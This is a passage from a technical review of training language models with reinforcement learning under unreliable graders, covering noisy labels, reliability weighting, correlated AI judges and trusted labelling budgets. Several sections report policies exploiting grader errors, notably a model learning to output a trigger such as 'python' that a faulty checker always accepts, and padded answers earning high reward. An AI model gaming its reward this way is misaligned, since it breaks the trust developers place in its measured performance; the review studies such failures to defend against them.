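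Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, had more success by replacing suspicious labels during training. They call a wrong label *active* if the policy sometimes produces it and *inactive* if it never does. After several passes through the data, their method replaces a problem's label with the policy's current most common answer if the share of samples giving the most common answer has been rising and the current one is also the most common over the run so far.

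They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks beforehand, on 800 problems. To create active labels, they took wrong answers that the policy gave during training. Average accuracy afterward was:

| Share of wrong labels | Inactive, GRPO | Inactive, relabeled | Active, GRPO | Active, relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
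| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Relabeling helped in all ten settings. With 4,000 problems and half the labels wrong, it added 3.6 points with active labels and 5.6 with inactive ones. The gains don't change smoothly with the share of wrong labels, so some of the differences between them are probably luck.

This does not support correction by error rates, because the method looks for the right answer to each problem instead of rescaling the reward. The method also depends on the policy finding that answer. Yang and colleagues' theory assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, and that skills learned from correctly labeled problems carry over to the mislabeled ones. On a hard prompt the first assumption often fails. If the wrong label is already the policy's most common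 answer, the vote leaves it in place. In their run with half the labels wrong, the most common answer was correct on over 90% of the problems selected for relabeling, but on fewer than 70% of the others.

### Weighting by reliability

A developer who knows J for each class of prompts can correct each class separately. The correction multiplies a class's advantages by 1/J, so the prompts with the least reliable rewards get the largest weights. Reliability weighting instead shrinks the advantages as J falls.

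Suppose a policy trains on equal numbers of answers from two classes of prompts, one with J = 0.9 and the other with J = 0.1. Assume that both classes would teach it the same skill and that their rewards are equally noisy. With weight w on each class, the ratio of signal to noise is proportional to

$$\frac{\sum w\,J}{\sqrt{\sum w^2}}$$

This ratio is largest when each weight is proportional to J. The table compares four choices of weights. Its last column gives the number of answers needed to reach the same ratio, as a multiple of the number needed with a perfect grader.

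| Treatment | Weight on the unreliable class, relative to the reliable one | Share of the signal from the unreliable class | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct by 1/J | 9 | 50% | 51 |
| No adjustment | 1 | 10% | 4.0 |
| Weight by J | 1/9 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| Drop the unreliable class | 0 | 0% | 2.5 |

Correction makes the two classes count equally, as they would with a perfect grader, but the policy needs more than 12 times as many answers as with no adjustment. Down-weighting the unreliable prompts is the most efficient method, and dropping them is almost as efficient. If the developer drops them before sampling and spends the whole budget on reliable prompts, the number of answers needed falls to 1.2 times the number with no adjustment.

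The calculation favors dropping because it assumes that both classes teach the same skill. If only the unreliable prompts require long proofs, a policy that gets 1.2% of its signal from them will learn almost nothing about long proofs. Correcting the rewards keeps these prompts' contribution in proportion, but at J = 0.1 the noise in those rewards may prevent the policy from learning anything else.

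GRPO's normalization cancels a weight that multiplies all the rewards on a prompt, so the developer has to multiply the advantages by the weight instead.

### Uncertainty about single answers

A reward model's scores may also be less certain for some answers to a prompt than for others. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models' scores for the same answer varied widely. In a simulation with three possible answers, one of which had a very uncertain score, training that ignored the uncertainty had a 39% chance of leaving the policy worse than it started, compared with 0.15% for training that moved the policy less toward answers with uncertain scores.

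For language models, Banerjee and colleagues multiplied the KL penalty on each answer by the variance of its reward. Over 80 runs per setting, the resulting policies varied less in quality than ordinary ones. The theory behind the method assumes that reward errors average zero and are independent between answers. Some of the experiments also assumed an unbiased judge, because the researchers asked a language model for a range of scores and defined the middle of the range as the true reward.

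Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, put the weight into GRPO's advantages. Their reward model predicts a range for each score, which they calibrate on held-out data so that it contains the true rating about 90% of the time. They convert the width of the range into a noise variance, σ²_noise, and subtract its group average from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the variance due to real differences, σ²_signal. The advantage becomes

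$$A_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}\cdot\frac{r_i-m}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}}$$

If noise could explain all the differences in a group, the advantages shrink toward zero, whereas ordinary GRPO would enlarge those differences to full size. (The conversion divides the whole width of the range by a number meant for half of it, so for normal errors it overstates the noise variance fourfold and shrinks the advantages more than intended.)

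In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, four answers to a request for a brief tip have an average score of 9. A padded, repetitive answer scores 20 and gets an advantage of +1.66, while a good short answer scores 8 and gets −0.15. The new weight nearly removes the padded answer's advantage. But the formula still uses the ordinary mean, which includes the score of 20, so training still discourages the good answer. Leaving the padded answer out would lower the mean to 5.3 and make the good answer's advantage positive.

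Pan and colleagues tested how well the ranges identify reliable scores. On HelpSteer, a set of rated answers, the reward model explained 54% of the variation in ratings among the half of the answers with the most certain scores, compared with 36% in a random half. The best competing method reached 53%. Pan and colleagues say in the abstract that their method reduces reward hacking and improves the trained policy, but their experiments cover only the prediction of ratings, and they leave evaluation in reinforcement learning to future work.

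A different approach is to lower an answer's reward when its score is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive such a *pessimistic* reward by imagining an adversary who may change the distribution of possible rewards but pays for moving it far. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, the result is

$$\tilde r = -\beta\,\log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

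where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the possible rewards. The approximation is exact if they follow a normal distribution. The formula covers several existing ways to combine the scores of an ensemble of reward models. A very large β gives the ensemble's average, a β near zero gives its lowest score, and the approximation matches a common rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, but it can misorder answers when β is small. Suppose eight of ten graders give an answer 1 and two give it 0. With β = 1, the exact formula gives 0.70 and the approximation 0.71. With β = 0.04, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, the exact formula gives 0.06 and the approximation −1.42. An answer that all ten graders reject gets 0 under both formulas, so at β = 0.04 the approximation ranks it above the answer that eight graders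 accept. Hahami and colleagues note that the approximation can fall below the lowest score in the ensemble. On hard prompts, graders may well disagree about the rare correct answer, and training with the approximation could then suppress that answer. The paper is theoretical and tests neither formula in training.

Pessimism also can't correct for a prompt that is unreliable as a whole. If the uncertainty is the same for every answer to a prompt, the penalty lowers all their rewards equally, and subtracting the group's mean removes the penalty. A weight on the advantages is not removed by this subtraction.

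### Hard filters and soft weights

If the developer knows J exactly, dropping unreliable prompts works almost as well as down-weighting them. Down-weighting is safer when the reliability estimates are poor. Gupta and Joshi report an example from Liao and colleagues, who trained policies on their own majority votes and used a software tool to check the answers. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the tool approved were correct. Giving approved answers more weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same tool as a filter made results worse.

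A checker with such low precision can still provide information. If 10% of a policy's answers are correct but 30% of the approved ones are, an approved answer is three times as likely to be correct as a random one. However, a filter discards every correct answer that the checker misses. Suppose nine of 20 answers are correct, five share the same mistake and the other six all differ. If the checker approves two of the five shared mistakes and nothing else, a filter makes that mistake the label. If approved answers count double instead, the correct answer still wins by nine votes to seven. The experiment weighted answers within a prompt, so it is only indirect evidence about weighting whole prompts.

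A filter can also select for the wrong property. Researchers who train classifiers on partly wrong labels often keep the examples with the smallest training loss, since those are more likely to have correct labels. When Yang and colleagues tried this with half the labels wrong and active, average accuracy fell to 18.1%, compared with 24.8% for the untrained model and 34.8% when problems were chosen at random. In reinforcement learning, a small loss often means that every answer in a group got the same reward, so the filter kept problems the policy could not learn from.

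### The cost of measuring reliability

Finding out whether a grader is any better than chance on a set of prompts takes many trusted labels. To distinguish a pairwise accuracy of 55% from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a developer needs

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\times\sqrt{0.55\times 0.45}}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

labeled pairs. With only 400 pairs, the test would miss the difference about half the time.

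Collecting this many labels for every prompt is impractical. At a pass rate of 1%, finding 780 correct answers to a single prompt would take about 78,000 samples, and anyone able to label them reliably would not need the weak grader for that prompt. Many developers could instead group prompts into ten classes, for example by subject and difficulty, and label 780 pairs for each class, or 7,800 in total.

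The pairs should come from many different prompts. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of rule-based checkers in which failures on eight answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.53. With that correlation, the eight answers provide about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones.

If the grader ranks 55% of 780 pairs correctly, the 95% interval for J still runs from about 0.03 to 0.17. A correction would then multiply the advantages by anything from 6 to 33, whereas a reliability weight would be small at either end. Errors in estimating J therefore do much less harm with weights than with corrections.

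A class average can also hide large differences between prompts. If J is 0.5 on half the prompts in a class and −0.3 on the other half, the class average is 0.1. Weighting the whole class by 0.1 reduces the harm from the bad half but also removes most of the useful training signal from the good half.

Programming is an exception because larger test suites can supply trusted verdicts with little effort. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, checking 16 sampled programs per problem was enough to predict which problems had tests that would accept wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the expected false acceptances. But the faulty tests had inflated the training reward without affecting accuracy on new problems, so such repairs do not always produce a better policy.

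### Disagreement, repetition and stated confidence

Where labels are too expensive, developers look for signs of unreliability in the graders' own output. They can run the same grader several times, compare different graders, or use the confidence that a grader reports. These methods can reveal random errors but are much worse at revealing mistakes that the graders share.

Asking one judge repeatedly shows only how much its verdicts vary. If GPT-4o makes the same mistake on the coloured-balls problem every time, its verdicts will agree perfectly. Retraining the judge with a different random seed does not fix this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that two Qwen judges that differed only in training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

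Adding judges from other developers helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. For k judges with an average error correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

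$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\varphi}$$

which gives 2.18 for Kohli's panel. However many judges a developer adds, the number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. On pairs from RewardBench, which are closer to what a reward model sees, the nine judges were worth 2.0. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 were worth 3.5, and changing the model family or the style of the prompt did not remove the shared errors.

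Voting therefore can't make near-chance judges much more accurate. Nine independent judges who are each right 55% of the time would reach 62% by majority vote, but three would reach only 57%. The same limit applies when judges' votes replace trusted labels. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but treating those votes as independent understates the variance of their average by a factor of nearly three.

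Kohli's panel of judges was right on 72.0% of items, about as often as its best member, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. Established methods that weight each judge's vote by the judge's accuracy closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct labels. Gupta and Joshi mention a method that models judges' shared biases and that beat majority voting on most benchmarks. No one has tested either approach inside reinforcement learning.

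A judge's stated confidence has a similar weakness, since a judge that has solved the problem wrongly may still report high confidence in its verdict. Calibration on labeled answers helps only if those answers resemble the ones being scored in training. Agnihotri and Kapoor's grader was calibrated on problems of mixed difficulty and was overconfident on hard ones. Pan and colleagues calibrate their ranges on data like the reward model's training set and warn that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy's answers change.

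Disagreement between judges still helps identify unreliable labels. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 290 of those (90.9%). On the other 681, the majority was right about 63% of the time. Keeping only the unanimous items would therefore have cut the error rate from 28% to 9%. But if the judges' errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine judges made the 29 remaining errors, so down-weighting items by disagreement would leave those errors at full weight, and sending disputed items to a trusted grader would miss them too.

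## Training on easier prompts and buying trusted labels for hard ones

Developers who drop the prompts that a grader can't grade reliably usually still want the policy to handle them. They can train on easier prompts with reliable rewards and hope the skills carry over, or they can buy a limited number of trusted labels for the hard prompts.

### Learning hard tasks from easy examples

The early evidence for transfer came from outside reinforcement learning. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, sorted science, trivia and arithmetic questions by measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. They gave Llama-2-70B eight or ten examples in its prompt, or fitted it to 160, and tested it on hard questions. To compare easy examples with hard ones, they calculated

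$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy}-\text{none}}{\text{hard}-\text{none}}$$

where each term is the accuracy on hard questions after learning from easy, hard or no examples. If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples recover 80% of the gap. The share was usually between 70% and 100%.

When hard examples cost twice as much as easy ones, spending the same money on easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. When hard labels were also wrong twice as often, easy examples gave better results on college-level science once the error rates reached 10% for easy labels and 20% for hard ones. Training helped less when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

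Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. Ten school questions can hardly teach college physics, so the result is weaker evidence about models that lack the skill.

### Reward models trained on easy problems

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a grader can transfer from easy problems to hard ones too. They split the MATH problems into easy ones (levels 1 to 3), for which they used the solutions, and hard ones (levels 4 and 5), for which they used only the questions. They trained a reward model to judge the steps of solutions to easy problems, then used it to grade answers to hard ones.

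This worked well for choosing among sampled answers. A 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on MATH-500 when the reward model weighted the votes of 1,024 samples, compared with 46.0% for a plain vote over 256. The advantage over plain voting was larger on hard problems. Reinforcement learning was less encouraging. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy. DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

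| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| Supervised, all problems | 51.7% | 13.7% |
| PPO, easy problems, answer key only | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO, all problems, with reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| DPO, easy problems, with reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| DPO, all problems, with reward model | 49.6% | 10.7% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that supervision on easy problems alone gave 34.0% overall, ahead of the 33.0% that earlier researchers had reached with supervision at all levels. But nearly all the improvement was on easy problems. The overall scores imply that about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise on hard problems from 14.9% to 16.0% amounts to three problems. With DPO, the model solved 14 fewer hard problems when training included hard questions that only the reward model could grade than when it used easy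 questions alone. A grader trained on easy problems can evidently be good enough to pick the best of many answers to a hard problem, yet still not be a safe reward for training on hard problems.

### How easy problems can crowd out hard ones

The *POPE* experiments tested transfer in reinforcement learning with exact answer checks. The researchers collected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed to solve in 128 attempts, then trained the model on these alone or mixed with easier ones. In their first mixing experiments, "easy" meant a success rate of about 30%. The table gives accuracy on the first attempt, except in the column for 16 attempts. HMMT is a harder competition than AIME.

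| Training problems | Hard set | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard + 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard, with partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard, with partial solutions, + 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

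Adding easy problems lowered the share of hard problems the policy solved but raised its scores on both competitions. The policy trained on the hard problems, so its scores on them may include memorized answers, whereas it did not train on the competition problems. The policy therefore learned something from the easy problems that transferred, but not to the problems furthest beyond its ability. A developer who dropped every hard prompt would train on easy problems alone, which none of these runs did.

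The researchers attribute the loss to *ray interference*, the tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving where it already earns rewards. Frequent updates from easy problems concentrate probability on familiar approaches, which can make the unusual approach that a hard problem needs even rarer. In an earlier anonymous version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, the share of problems that a policy failed in all 16 attempts fell and then rose during an ordinary run. After step 150, the policy failed all 16 attempts on some problems that it could solve before training.

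Dilution may explain part of the loss. With 1,000 easy problems added, hard ones make up only a fifth of the prompts, so each may get fewer attempts. A small experiment pairing a hard problem with a single easy one suggests that relatedness also matters. The policy learned the hard problem much more slowly alongside an unrelated easy problem than alongside a closely related one, although it initially solved both easy problems about equally often. (The paper is inconsistent about whether the related problem helped slightly or also slowed learning.) So for a developer relying on transfer, similarity to the hard prompts may matter as much as difficulty.

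### Starting from part of a solution

POPE shows the policy the beginning of a human-written solution to each hard problem. The researchers tried openings of several lengths and kept the shortest one from which the untrained policy reached the right answer at least once. If none worked, they used a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. The policy continued from the human text but was not trained to imitate it, and the checker rewarded correct final answers.

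Training the policy with the opening steps of a solution also improves its performance on the same problems without them. The researchers think this happens because a reasoning model restates and revisits the given steps, so its own attempts can later pass through similar points. When they told the policy not to repeat any of the given text, it solved more problems with the openings but fewer without them, as this explanation predicts. A policy trained to copy whole solutions reached only 2.0% on the hard set, and its AIME score fell from 48.1% to 33.9%.

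Partial solutions raise low pass rates. They don't make a grader more reliable, but they might still help when it is weak. In the simplified picture used earlier, a pass rate x grows at the rate x(1 − x)J, so an opening that raises x from 1% to 30% makes learning about 21 times faster at the same J. This speedup applies to the prompt with the opening, and the skill must still transfer to the prompt without it. The POPE experiments used exact checks throughout, so they don't test whether partial solutions help with a weak grader.

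### Using a true checker on some steps

Egashira and colleagues rationed trusted grading by replacing their faulty checker with a perfect one on every tenth or every second training step. For errors that had caused a plateau, using the perfect checker every tenth step was enough to turn the plateau into a delay. For an error that had caused a collapse, this only slowed the collapse slightly, and preventing it required the perfect checker every second step.

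In most cases, the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the steps that used it produced no updates, and the policy learned only from the steps that used the true checker.

A rough calculation suggests why the collapse was harder to prevent. Suppose the true checker handles a share t of the steps. Ordinary solutions are correct with probability p, so their average reward is p under either checker. Answers with a trigger such as "python" are always wrong but receive an average reward of 1 − t. Ordinary solutions therefore receive more reward only when p is above 50% at t = 0.5, or above 90% at t = 0.1, which is about the level that training with a perfect checker eventually reached. Recovery is difficult once most answers contain the trigger. At the 0.6% to 2% accuracy seen in the collapsed runs,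 92% to 98% of groups of four answers contain no correct one, so even a perfect checker produces almost no updates.

In a run of 500 steps with 64 problems per step, using trusted grading on every second step means grading 16,000 problems that way, and using it on every tenth step means grading 3,200. This costs almost nothing for arithmetic problems but would be very expensive if experts had to supply the labels.

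### Choosing which problems to label

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, used trusted labels for selected problems instead of selected steps. Each label is the correct answer to a problem and can be used to grade any number of attempts. They trained Qwen3 base models on competition-style mathematics problems, with trusted labels for 20% of them and the policy's majority vote as the label for others.

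To decide where a label is worth most, they compared the advantages from the vote with those from the true answer. Suppose four attempts give 12, 12, 15 and 9, and the correct answer is 15. The vote picks 12, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, whereas they should be −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 and −0.58. The value of the label is the distance between the two lists:

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (A_i^*-A_i)^2}\approx 3.55$$

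A developer can't calculate this distance before buying the label. The paper's method, CARE, therefore trains two small networks to predict it from the spread of the answers, their lengths and the policy's internal states. CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimated reliability and scales down their advantages according to its confidence. It buys labels for the remaining problems with the largest predicted distance and drops the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

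| Labels used in training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true, chosen at random, plus votes | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true, largest actual distance, plus votes | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% true, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Training with labels for randomly chosen problems still collapsed, while training with CARE stayed stable. But the random run also trained on votes for the other 80% of problems, including the many wrong ones that CARE would have dropped. When Wang and colleagues removed the votes from the competing runs and trained only on the labeled problems, all of those runs improved. Much of CARE's advantage therefore comes from dropping bad votes. Which problems got labels also mattered, since accuracy fell when CARE picked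 at random among the problems whose votes it had flagged as unreliable.

The distance formula also implies that CARE tends to pass over problems where the vote is wrong and none of the G attempts is correct. The true advantages on such a problem are all zero, so the distance is √G, or 2 in a group of four. If the vote is wrong but at least one attempt is correct, the distance is always more than √(2G), or 2.83. This ranking makes sense for training, because labeling a problem that the policy never solves only removes a misleading update, and dropping the problem does the same without a label.

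### Checking only the majority answer

In mathematics, a formal proof can replace a purchased label. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) take the policy's most common answer to a problem, translate the claim that it is correct into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and search for a proof. If the search succeeds, every attempt with that answer gets a reward of 1. Each group of attempts needs only one check, however many different answers it contains. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained this way scored about as well as policies trained on true labels, for example 35.40 against 35.56 averaged over nine benchmarks. But the translation into Lean can go wrong, and they put the precision of the whole process at 84.5%, so about 15 in 100 accepted answers are wrong.

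A failed search doesn't prove the answer wrong, so Chen and colleagues use a different reward in these cases. They lower the reward for the most common answer and favor the more popular of the remaining ones. Suppose four of eight attempts answer 12, three answer 15 and one answers 9, and the search finds no proof for 12. With a penalty strength of 1, the rewards are −0.25 for 12, +0.33 for 15 and 0 for 9. This keeps a wrong consensus from growing, but it pushes the policy toward 15 without evidence that 15 is correct. If 12 was correct but the proof was too difficult to find, the update makes the correct answer less likely.

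Both problems are likely to be worse on hard prompts. Proofs are harder to find, and a correct answer that appears in one attempt out of 20 is seldom the most common answer, so the proof search usually leaves it out.

### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

On open-ended requests, a stronger but slower AI judge can serve as the trusted grader. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, compare the two kinds of grader on the hard part of RM-Bench, where style can mislead the grader. A leading reward model ranked 46.6% of pairs correctly, while DeepSeek-R1, acting as a judge, ranked 78.9% correctly. But a judge that reasons at length is far too slow to grade every answer during training.

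The reward model compares two answers at a time and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. If a pair is too unfamiliar, the judge compares the two answers instead. An answer's advantage is the average result of its comparisons with the rest of its group. With the same number of judge calls, sending the judge unfamiliar pairs improved accuracy and the trained policies more than sending it random pairs.

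This depends on the cheap grader identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) requires this of any judge that asks for help, and notes that language models report their uncertainty unreliably. The estimate by Xu and colleagues doesn't rely on asking the model directly, but the reward model can still misjudge a pair that looks familiar.

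When developers know which way a checker errs, they can use a simpler rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, TinyV uses a small language model to recheck only the answers that a rule-based checker rejected, which adds 2.6 to 2.8 points and makes each step take 6% longer. This rule is less attractive on hard prompts because most answers are wrong, so the small model rechecks nearly all of them and has many more chances to accept a wrong one.

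### Splitting a fixed number of labels

Suppose a developer can afford correct answers to 1,000 hard problems and has 10,000 similar problems that only a weak grader can score. The developer can use the correct answers to train the policy directly or to test whether the weak grader is worth using.

This comparison assumes that all the problems teach the same skill, that each gets the same number of attempts, and that the grader's errors are random. If the developer weights each problem by J, a problem scored by the weak grader is worth J² labeled problems under the 1/J² rule. All 10,000 problems together are worth 2,500 labeled problems at J = 0.5, but only 100 at J = 0.1. The table gives the value of several plans in labeled problems. The developer measures J by having the grader rank one correct and one wrong answer to each problem set aside.

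| Plan | J = 0.5 | J = 0.1 | J = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on 1,000 labels, ignore the grader | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Train on 1,000 labels, trust the grader fully | 3,270 | 360 | Harmful |
| Measure with 100, use the grader if J seems above 0.3 | 3,400 | 900 | 900 |
| Measure with 780, use the grader if J seems positive | 2,720 | 320 | 220 |

A rough measurement of J is worth making. With 100 pairs, the standard error of J is about 0.1, which is enough to separate 0.5 from 0.1 nearly every time. The developer loses a tenth of the labels if the grader is poor and more than triples their value if it is good. Measuring a near-chance grader precisely is not worth the labels it takes. Showing that J = 0.1 is above zero takes about 780 pairs, and the grader then contributes the equivalent of only 100 labels. The developer would need about 78,000 unlabeled problems to make up for the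 labels used in the measurement. On prompts with very low pass rates, the weak grader contributes even less than J² suggests.

The 100 measuring problems are more useful if the developer keeps them out of training. The developer can then reuse them at each checkpoint to measure the policy's accuracy and the grader's J, and notice when the policy starts to exploit a systematic error in the grader. A good J at the start doesn't guarantee a good J later, as the "python" checker showed. The problems should be a random sample, because choosing those with suspicious votes or uncertain scores would make the grader look worse than it is.

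### Hard prompts that neither approach reaches

Training on easy prompts requires a reliable grader for them and enough overlap between the skills needed for easy and hard prompts. It doesn't require answers to the hard problems, but the developer needs some trusted labels on them to tell whether the skills transferred. Sun and colleagues trained without answers to hard problems, but they used validation problems from all five difficulty levels to choose checkpoints.

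Buying labels for hard prompts helps only if someone or something can judge the answers and the policy sometimes answers correctly. If the policy never answers correctly, the labels produce no update. Giving the policy part of a solution can help, but only if someone already has a solution.

Neither approach helps with a problem if the policy almost never solves it, nobody can supply a partial solution, and solving it requires a step that easier problems don't teach. Open research questions can be like this. A proof checker could verify a correct proof that no person had found, but it can't reward the policy until the policy writes one.

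A separate problem is that the grader can be confidently wrong on some prompts, and a developer may train on them as if they were easy. Random spot checks can find some of these prompts, but a trusted expert may have to grade many ordinary answers to find each one.
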